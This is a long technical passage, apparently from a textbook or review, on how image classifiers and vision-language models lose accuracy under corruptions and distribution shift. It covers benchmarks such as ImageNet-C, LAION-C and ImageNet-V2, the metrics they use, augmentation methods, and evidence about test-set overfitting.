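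Training undefended networks on far more images would test whether scarce data or fragile features make them vulnerable. If the main problem is noise in the weights from too little data, robust accuracy should rise even without adversarial training. If the cause is fragile features, robust accuracy should stay near zero, because those features still predict the label however large the training set is.

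The relabelling experiment can distinguish fragile features from tilted boundaries. A new network should learn nothing from changes along directions that carry no information about the class, as happened with Nakkiran's examples. A network trained on the images altered by Ilyas and colleagues reached 43.7% accuracy, so at least some of the alterations carried real information. Repeating the experiment with many kinds of attack and network would show whether fragile features or tilted boundaries are more common.

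## Measuring accuracy on noisy, blurred and weathered images

Poor light, camera shake and fog can degrade a photograph without any attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-C benchmark to measure how much such damage lowers a classifier's accuracy. They altered the ImageNet validation images in 15 ways, each at five strengths, so a full test includes 75 damaged versions of every image. They made CIFAR-10-C from CIFAR-10 in the same way.

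### Fifteen kinds of damage

Three of the corruptions add noise. Gaussian noise is common in low light, shot noise comes from light arriving in separate particles, and impulse noise scatters wrongly coloured pixels. Four others imitate the blur caused by a badly focused lens, a frosted window, a moving camera or a camera moving quickly towards the object. The weather group contains snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness. The last group, digital damage, contains changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

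The lowest strength often leaves a picture almost unharmed, while the highest can make it hard to recognise. The programs vary the damage at random where possible, so no two images get the same fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich save the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, because it should measure how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. Earlier experiments had found that networks fine-tuned on one type of blur didn't learn to handle others. They provide four extra corruptions for tuning, such as spattered mud and oversaturated colours. They also allow training with other distortions, including uniform noise, even though it looks much like the test's Gaussian noise.

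### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

To score a classifier $f$, an experimenter measures its top-1 error $E^f_{s,c}$ on each corruption $c$ at each severity $s$, then computes the corruption error:

$$\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition. An mCE of 80 means that a classifier makes roughly 80% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 80% of images wrong. Scores can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has an mCE of 104.4, although it is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images.

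Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Dividing puts the two on a common scale but also gives more weight to improvements on easy corruptions. Reducing the error rate by one percentage point lowers the corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness and by 1.1 for impulse noise. They note that any baseline would work. With a baseline that misclassified every image, mCE would be the ordinary average error.

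A classifier with few errors on clean images can have a good mCE even if damage hurts it badly. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for JPEG compression. Compression raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 60.7%, or 17 points, and raises the error of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many later papers start from, from 23.9% to about 47%, or 23 points. ResNet-50's corruption error is 77 because it still makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed images, but its relative corruption error is 132 because compression adds more mistakes to its total than to AlexNet's.

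### ResNet-50 against AlexNet

ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images. Its mCE is 76.7, so it makes about three quarters as many on damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich list AlexNet's error rate for each corruption in an appendix. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by these rates gives its own error rates, and therefore its accuracy. The table averages over the five strengths of each corruption.

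| Images | AlexNet accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 11.4% | 29% |
| Shot noise | 10.6% | 27% |
| Impulse noise | 7.7% | 23% |
| Defocus blur | 18.0% | 39% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 17.4% | 26% |
| Motion blur | 21.4% | 39% |
| Zoom blur | 20.2% | 36% |
| Snow | 13.3% | 32% |
| Frost | 17.3% | 38% |
| Fog | 18.1% | 46% |
| Brightness | 43.5% | 68% |
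| Contrast | 14.7% | 39% |
| Elastic stretching | 35.4% | 45% |
| Pixelation | 28.2% | 45% |
| JPEG compression | 39.3% | 53% |
| Average of the 15 | 21.1% | 39% |

Common corruptions at these strengths lower ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 percentage points on average, which is nearly half of its correct answers. The drop ranges from 8 points for brightness to 53 for impulse noise.

The gap between 55 and 76.7 makes the comparison with AlexNet look clearer than it is. ResNet-50 is almost 20 points more accurate than AlexNet on clean images and 18 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Corruption lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 35 points and ResNet-50's by 37, which gives ResNet-50 a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between the two models, and that better scores on corrupted images came mostly from better classification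 in general.

That conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the percentage points of accuracy lost. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it has less accuracy to lose, and on impulse noise it has almost none left. ResNet-50 is clearly better when we measure the share of clean accuracy each network keeps, which is 51% for ResNet-50 and 37% for AlexNet. Both measures are valid, but a claim that a newer network is "more robust" means little unless the measure is specified.

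Some networks improved on corrupted images by more than their clean accuracy would suggest. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4). ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, has one point less clean error and an mCE of 68.2. Larger versions had even lower mCEs, such as 62.2 for ResNeXt-101. Making networks smaller raised the mCE.

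### Answers that change from frame to frame

A classifier could also give unstable answers when a picture hardly changes at all. To test this, Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-P, which turns each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and in others it rotates, tilts or grows slightly brighter. There are ten kinds of sequence. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes:

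$$\text{FP}^f=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{I}\big[f(x_j^{(i)})\neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big]$$

Noise has no natural order in time, so for noise sequences the formula compares every frame with the clean first frame. Dividing a classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and averaging the flip rates over the ten kinds of sequence gives the mean flip rate.

When a picture gradually changes in size, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changes its answer at 15.6% of steps. When a picture slides one pixel at a time, ResNet-50 has a flip rate of 44, which corresponds to a changed answer at 4.8% of shifts. That is about one and a half changes per picture over 30 shifts, even though the object stays the same.

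Flip probability ignores the labels, so a classifier that gave every image the same answer would get a perfect score of zero. It therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy. It also doesn't follow mCE closely. VGG-19, an older network, is worse than ResNet-18 on corrupted images, with an mCE of 88.9 against 84.7, but its answers are more stable, with a mean flip rate of 66.9 against 72.8.

Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial examples, trains a network to give similar scores to a picture and its attacked version. Other researchers soon broke the defence, but it produced one of the largest gains in stability, cutting the mean flip probability of a ResNet-50 by 41% on a reduced-size version of ImageNet-P. Training against attacks can thus make answers steadier under ordinary small changes even when it doesn't stop a determined attacker.

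### Training on altered pictures

Repairing a damaged image before classifying it can increase errors. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard noise-removal program on the test images, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the program removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Evening out the contrast of each region worked better, with an mCE of 74.5 after five epochs of fine-tuning on images processed this way.

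Larger gains came from changing the training pictures. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a style-transfer program to repaint ImageNet photographs in the style of various paintings. A repainted cat keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur, so a network has to rely less on texture. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures has an mCE of 69.3.

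Dan Hendrycks, Norman Mu and colleagues used a simpler method in *AugMix* (2020). For each training picture, it applies several random chains of operations such as rotating, shearing and reducing the number of colours. It blends the results, then blends that mixture with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network when its predictions for the original and two such mixtures differ. The method excludes operations that overlap with the benchmark, such as changes in contrast and brightness. ResNet-50's mCE fell to 65.3, and its clean error also fell slightly. On CIFAR-10-C, where researchers usually report plain average error, a wide residual network's error fell from 26.9% to 11.2%.

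DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues, sends each training picture through a second network built to reproduce or sharpen images. It randomly alters that network's weights and internal signals, which distorts the picture in ways nobody designed by hand. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment alone had an mCE of 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6. Together, the two methods raised average accuracy on damaged images from about 39% to roughly 58%, with no change to the network's design and about the same clean accuracy.

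### Updating the normalisation at test time

ResNet-50 and many networks like it contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal $z$ to a standard range:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, the program records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each signal, and the trained network keeps using those values. Damaged images can shift the signals so far that the stored values no longer match them.

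Suppose a signal that responds to edges had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. A strong edge that produced 18 was normalized to $(18-10)/4=2$, well above average. In fog every response might halve, so the same edge produces 9. Normalizing with the training values gives $(9-10)/4=-0.25$, so the next layer receives the value of a slightly weak edge. Across the foggy images, the signal has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and normalizing with those values gives $(9-5)/2=2$ again.

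Steffen Schneider and colleagues made this correction in *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020). They recomputed the means and standard deviations from the damaged test images, without using any labels or changing the weights. This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, and from 53.6 to 45.4 when the network had been trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

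With only a few test images, the new statistics are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blended them with the stored ones. For $n$ test images with mean $\mu_t$ and a stored mean $\mu_s$, the blend is

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

where $N$ sets how much to trust the stored value. Even a single image helped the ordinary ResNet-50, and 32 were enough to beat the previous best result for that design.

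| ResNet-50 version | mCE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 |
| Evened-out contrast | 74.5 |
| Repainted pictures | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 65.3 |
| Ordinary training, updated normalisation | 62.2 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, updated normalisation | 45.4 |

The rows with updated normalisation aren't quite comparable with the others, because those networks used other images with the same damage to update their normalisation statistics. Schneider and colleagues argue that this is often realistic, since a camera in fog takes many foggy pictures. It is less realistic for a website that receives one photo from each of a thousand phones. The method also requires a network that stores normalisation statistics, which vision transformers usually don't do because they normalise each image separately.

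### Whether the gains carry over to other damage

A lower mCE helps a deployed classifier only if the gain extends to types of damage outside the list of 15. Hendrycks and Dietterich's selection gives reason to doubt that it does. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, point out that the list contains three types of noise and four types of blur but no rotations, shifts or hidden parts.

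In one study, researchers trained a separate ResNet-18 on each type of noise and each type of blur, using ImageNet pictures grouped into five broad classes. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on damaged images by its accuracy on clean ones. On salt-and-pepper noise, an ordinary network scored 0.79 and one trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.98. On defocus blur, the ordinary network scored 0.61 and one trained with motion blur scored 0.90. Training on one type of noise or blur therefore helped with other types of the same kind. Noise and blur make up seven of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a training method that happens to include a similar noise and a similar blur could improve results on almost half of the benchmark.

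The blur result seems to contradict the earlier finding that fine-tuning on one blur doesn't help with others. The difference may come from the task, since telling a bird from a fish needs much less detail than telling apart 1,000 classes. The task may also affect how much JPEG compression matters. Laugros and colleagues dropped it from their list because their network lost less than 3% of its accuracy on compressed images, but on ImageNet-C it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 23 points.

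In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie used a network's internal features to measure how similar two image alterations look. They then found each corruption's distance from the most similar pictures that a training method produces. They used the nearest pictures instead of the average because a network may need only a few similar examples to learn from. Error on a corruption tended to be lower when the match was closer.

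They then built a second benchmark from corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C, such as sparkles, ripples of refracted light and patterns of concentric waves. Recent training methods that had done well on ImageNet-C did markedly worse on it. Part of their earlier success had therefore come from training that resembled the test, even though their designers had followed the rule against training on the test corruptions themselves. The gains still matter, because noise and blur are common in real pictures. But an mCE of 53.6 is better evidence about those 15 corruptions and similar ones than about image damage in general.

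### Test corruptions that web images already contain

Researchers can follow the rule against training on ImageNet-C only if they know what is in their training data, and many later vision models learned from billions of pictures scraped from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of such pictures, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed images. A web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar corruptions more than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

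A test of models trained on computer-generated pictures supports the idea that ordinary photographs give classifiers practice with flawed images. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs fell from 80.1% accuracy on clean images to 56.3% with shot noise, losing less than a third of its accuracy. One trained on generated pictures fell from 42.9% to 5.1%, losing almost nine tenths. The study attributes this larger loss to generated pictures lacking the flaws found in real ones. They may also differ from photographs in other ways, as the low clean accuracy suggests.

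Training on web data alone does not guarantee robustness to corruptions, though. In the same comparison, CLIP, which learned to match web pictures with their captions, kept 65% of its clean accuracy under shot noise, while ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, kept 85%.

Li and colleagues responded with six distortions too strange to be common on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different image of similar colour.
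- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws it as bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes and Stickers cover parts of it with figures or with patches of other images.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

LAION-C applies each of its distortions at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation images, grouped into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and bottle. On a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, the models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60% at every strength, and many models had similar scores. On LAION-C, accuracy fell much further and the models' scores varied more.

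A classifier may have low accuracy on distorted images because the distortion is unfamiliar or because it has made the object unrecognizable. To check which, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a very large vision transformer on over 336,000 training images with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
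| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Training the same model on the six distortions raised its average accuracy from about 57% to 88%, so most of the pictures still contained enough information to classify them. The gain also suggests that LAION-C would quickly lose its value as a test if developers trained on it.

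Difficulty is weaker evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, because Li and colleagues set the highest corruption strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. Low scores at that level are therefore part of the test's design. Their other measure, which compares the statistics of image features between two collections, doesn't have this problem. It gives a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

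A test of unfamiliar corruptions has to use ones that cameras and weather rarely produce. LAION-C is therefore useful for measuring how well a model handles unfamiliar corruptions, but it is a poor guide to how the model will perform in the rain. ImageNet-C now tests familiar corruptions, and performance on those still matters to anyone who uses a classifier outdoors, whether or not the model learned to handle them by training on similar images.

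### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in words. Researchers usually test them with multiple-choice questions, but a model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) therefore also ran every test in *VLM-RobustBench* without the picture. They define visual gain as accuracy with the clean picture minus accuracy with no picture, and divide the accuracy lost to each corruption by this gain. A result of 100% means that the model does no better with the corrupted picture than with no picture.

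One study tested nine models from four families using 133 image alterations of varying kind and strength. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, the models answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly with clean pictures, and their reported scores imply an average loss of only 1.7 to 3.5 points with altered ones. This loss isn't comparable to ResNet-50's 37 points on ImageNet-C, because choosing among a few answers is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, and many of the 133 alterations are mild.

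A few alterations did far more harm than the average suggests. The most damaging ones enlarged or stretched the picture, and the worst lowered each model's accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down reduced accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at their highest strength. How bad an image looked to a person was a poor guide to the drop in accuracy. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while frosted-glass blur at its mildest setting lowered it by 8.1. A benchmark that averages over all alterations would hide these differences, and a developer whose software resizes pictures badly would care mostly about the enlarging and stretching results.

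On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions that depend more on reasoning, one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did slightly better with altered pictures. Its mean relative loss was −6.8%. Because its visual gain was only 7.1 points, this is an average improvement of about half a point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions. That is too small to be evidence that damage helps.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities behind the answers less reliable. Their benchmark, Bench-C, applies 19 corruptions at five strengths to 849 questions. They chose these from a pool of 4,000, favouring questions on which corruption made three small models change their answers, so the losses are larger than on typical questions. Averaged over all corruptions and strengths,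 accuracy fell by 4.0 to 11.5 points for all 13 models compared, so any gains must come from particular corruptions or strengths.

Over all models and corruptions, corrupting the images changed 12.0% of answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy rises whenever the second number is larger, even if the model has become less dependable. For example, if blur corrects six answers in a hundred and spoils five, accuracy rises by one point, even if the model's confidence in its other correct answers drops from 90% to 60%.

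Sui and colleagues measure this with the gap between confidence and correctness. If $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the model's chosen answer, then

$$\mathcal{C}=\big|\,\mathbb{I}[\text{answer correct}]-p_{\max}\big|$$

A correct answer given with 90% confidence has a gap of 0.1, and a wrong one given with 90% confidence has a gap of 0.9. Their score for a damaged picture starts from the change in this gap, $\Delta\mathcal{C}$, and adds penalties that depend on $\Delta\mathcal{S}$, the change in how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options:

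$$\text{RAS}=-\Delta\mathcal{C}-[\Delta\mathcal{C}]_+[-\Delta\mathcal{S}]_+-[\Delta\mathcal{S}]_+[-\Delta\mathcal{C}]_+$$

The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first penalty applies when a model becomes both worse and more decisive. Suppose it gives four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the first option is wrong. After blurring, the probabilities are 90%, 4%, 3% and 3%, so the model's top choice is still wrong and its accuracy is unchanged. The gap grows by 0.3 and the spread shrinks by 0.47, so the score is $-0.3-0.3\times0.47$, or about $-0.44$.

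This hidden damage is real but usually small. When a correct answer stayed correct, the average gap grew by 0.019, so confidence fell by about two percentage points. Answers that went from right to wrong had an average score of $-0.709$, so most of the harm was in errors that already lower accuracy.

Sui and colleagues also found that stronger corruption raised scores on questions the models had first got wrong and lowered them further on the others. Any disturbance would have some of this effect, because a wrong answer can't become more wrong. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 pictures that two compact models had both handled correctly, so the test couldn't show an improvement. Each model lost three points.

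### Synthetic weather and real weather

All these benchmarks use software to damage pictures that were fine to begin with, and a fog program only imitates fog.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared synthetic and real corruptions on street scenes. Their models do semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on, so the results may not fully carry over to whole-image classification. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street pictures, on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 corruptions at the middle strength and on ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

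| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Models ranked in much the same order on synthetic snow as on real snow, even though the two look different to a person. Synthetic fog was a poor substitute for real fog, and synthetic frost predicted results on real fog better, which suggests that a corruption's name doesn't reliably show what it measures. Changing the brightness of a daytime picture does little to reproduce a night scene, where the light comes from headlamps and street lights.

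Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding from the overall figure that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. A high correlation can help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show how accurate the chosen model will be in real fog. The correlation may also come partly from general skill, because a model that labels streets well in sunshine tends to do well on both damaged sets. Correlating each model's drop relative to its clear-weather score, instead of its raw score, would separate that general skill from any real resemblance between the two kinds of damage. Comparisons across many models also test whether corruption scores predict accuracy on photographs that differ from the training set but have no visible damage.

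## Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

Classifiers can also lose accuracy on new, unaltered photographs. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. They tested 34 models on the new CIFAR-10 images and 67 on the new ImageNet images, and every model scored lower than on the original test set. ResNet-50 lost 12.8 percentage points on the new ImageNet test set, compared with an average of about 37 on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. The smaller loss is harder to explain, because the new images were meant to be similar to the originals.

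### Two thousand new CIFAR-10 images

CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, which has a search keyword for every thumbnail and many suitable thumbnails that CIFAR-10 didn't use. Recht and colleagues found an exact copy of each CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images and noted its keyword. The keywords matter because some classes contain an unusual mix of images. The most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of passenger jets would have been a different test. The researchers used the 25 most common keywords for each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10.

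One researcher took the role of the original student labellers. For each keyword, the researcher looked at the existing CIFAR-10 images, then picked new ones from the remaining thumbnails, following the original instruction sheet. A second researcher checked the roughly 9,000 candidates and removed any that were unclear or broke the rules. They then drew 2,000 images at random, giving each keyword the same share as in CIFAR-10, and removed near-duplicates after comparing each image by eye with its ten nearest neighbours. They didn't run any classifier on the images until the set was finished, so no model could influence the selection.

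The new set, CIFAR-10.1, is deliberately small. Some keywords had few good thumbnails left, so a larger set would have needed more doubtful ones, which could have made the test harder.

### Ten thousand new ImageNet images

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the validation set, which researchers often use to tune their models. They searched Flickr for the synonyms of each class name and downloaded photographs taken and uploaded between July 2012 and July 2013, the year after ImageNet's final 2012 release. For classes with too few good images, they extended the period to July 2014. They didn't search the original years, which would have avoided any change over time, because ImageNet might already have used up the best pictures. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a network trained on ImageNet. They collected 208,145 candidates.

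Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers could not rehire the original workers from 2010 to 2012, so they mixed at least six original validation images into every grid to measure how often the new workers selected them.

They then chose ten new images per class with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. Suppose the workers had judged 20 old images of a class, and ten had a frequency of at least 0.8, six were between 0.6 and 0.8, and four were between 0.4 and 0.6. The ten new images would include five, three and two from these ranges. Matching each class separately matters because people agree on some classes much more than on others. Images of African elephants usually scored between 0.8 and 1.0,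 while images of nails scored much lower because workers confused the fastener with fingernails. When a range had no candidates left, the researchers took an image from the next higher range. This affected 0.8% of the images and made the test slightly easier.

Finally, they reviewed every image by hand over 33 rounds, replacing mislabelled pictures, near-duplicates and groups that looked unlike the originals. In one round, about half of the great white sharks were museum models or statues, more than in the old set, so they replaced some with photos of live sharks. The result is the main version of ImageNet-V2, which researchers still use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, includes it among its tests of natural distribution shift.

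### How far accuracy fell

The models in the table range from the oldest designs to the best of 2018. Random features is a method that predates deep networks, and cuda-convnet is an early convolutional network from the creator of AlexNet. The last column is each model's error rate on the new images divided by its error rate on the old ones.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Errors multiplied by |
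|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 1.5 |
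| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the model. Recht and colleagues give the range for ImageNet as 11 to 14 points, although their full results for convolutional networks run from 10.3 to 13.6. Three older models built on Fisher vectors, which summarise hand-designed image features, lost 6 to 11 points. Their accuracy on the old images was only 21% to 35%, so it had less room to fall.

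PNASNet's top-5 accuracy also fell, from 96.2% to 90.1%. This measure counts an answer as right if the labelled class is among the five highest-scored ones. On the old images, the best entries in the ImageNet competition had scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014. Recht and colleagues therefore equate the loss to about five years of progress.

Better models generally lost fewer points, but their errors grew by a larger factor. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, an earlier version of the experiment with 30 models, where the error rates of several accurate networks tripled. Whether the newer networks are more robust to the change therefore depends on the measure, as it did when ResNet-50 and AlexNet were compared on corrupted images. PyramidNet lost only 2.9 points, but someone who has to deal with each mistake would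 see nearly three times as many on the new images.

### Overfitting or a different distribution

Recht and colleagues divide these drops into three gaps, each with a different possible cause. ResNet-152 got 21.7% of the old ImageNet images wrong and 33.0% of the new ones, a difference of 11.3 points. If its true error rate were 25.0% on the distribution behind the old images and 32.5% on the one behind the new images, the distribution gap would be 7.5 points. The adaptivity gap, which comes from years of choosing models on the old test set, would be 3.3 points, and the generalization gap, which comes from chance in drawing the new sample, would be 0.5.

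Random sampling error is too small to explain the drops, and one model's scores aren't enough to tell whether the cause is overfitting to the original test images or a difference between the old and new images. Recht and colleagues therefore compared models from different years. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if overfitting caused the drops, their lead over earlier models should shrink on the new images.

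Later models kept their advantage over earlier ones on the new test sets. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from AlexNet to PNASNet by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment beat cuda-convnet by 9.9 points on the original test set and by 18.0 on the new one. The rankings barely changed, with no model moving more than four places out of 34 on CIFAR-10 or more than five out of 67 on ImageNet.

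Straight lines describe the relation between old and new accuracy well. With accuracies in percent, the fitted lines are

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

For ResNet-152, the ImageNet line gives $1.11\times78.3-20.2=66.7$, close to the measured 67.0%. For ResNet-50 it gives 64.3%, one point too high. A slope above 1 means each extra point on the old test set came with more than one extra point on the new one. The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why both are above 1.

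Overfitting that grew with each generation of models would have lowered the slopes. If 6 of the 26.4 points between AlexNet and PNASNet had come only from tuning to the old images, the two models would have differed by about 20 points on the new images, all else being equal. Recht and colleagues conclude that the distribution gap probably caused most of the drop.

The slopes are strong evidence against severe overfitting, but they don't rule out a milder form. A perfect classifier would score 100% on both test sets, even if one were harder, so the accuracy gap must shrink as models approach 100%. This alone pushes the slope above 1 and could mask some growth in overfitting, especially on CIFAR-10, where the best models make few errors.

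Recht and colleagues say they can't rule out another form of overfitting. If tuning had raised every model's score on the old images by the same 5 points, the line would sit lower but have the same slope. Detecting this would require unused images from the original collection, and they know of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They suggest that creators of future benchmarks hide a second test set for several years. Researchers later came closer to this check with data from the competition website Kaggle and with MNIST.

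Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why so much reuse of the test sets may have done so little harm. The first draws on the Ladder, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's method for running competition leaderboards. It reports a new best score only when a model beats the previous best by a clear margin, so competitors learn little from small, lucky gains. Researchers may do something similar unintentionally, since they mostly build on clear improvements. The second is that training methods produce only a narrow range of models. If those models make similar mistakes, luck has little effect on which one scores best or by how much. Recht and colleagues found that convolutional networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10, but they don't consider this enough to decide between the two explanations.

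### Other explanations for the drop

CIFAR-10 is small enough to retrain networks many times, so Recht and colleagues used it to test several simpler explanations.

**Near-duplicates.** Most networks correctly classify nearly all of the near-duplicates, which make up 8% of the old test set. For a network with 93% accuracy overall, the accuracy $a$ on the remaining images follows from

$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08\times1.00$$

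This gives $a\approx0.924$. Removing the near-duplicates would therefore lower the old score by about 0.6 points, far less than the 8 points such networks lost.

Designers may have tuned their networks' settings to the old test set. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each training step. Recht and colleagues tried a grid of 175 combinations of three settings on a VGG network, and the best one raised its accuracy on the new images only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

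To test whether an unlucky split of the original data explained the drop in accuracy, Recht et al. five times held out part of the training images as a test set and trained on the rest together with the old test images. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images, compared with 84.9% on the new test set. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of about 92.6% on the five held-out sets and 84.7% on the new images. These results suggest that an unlucky split was not the cause. They are also evidence against overfitting to the original test images, because a network tuned to those images should do worse on others from the same dataset. The evidence against overfitting is not conclusive, since researchers also choose designs that fit the training images well.

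Ships made up 8% of the images in the new CIFAR-10 test set instead of 10%. In a version with exactly 200 images per class, weaker models gained around 0.3 points of accuracy, while the best model's accuracy drop stayed the same.

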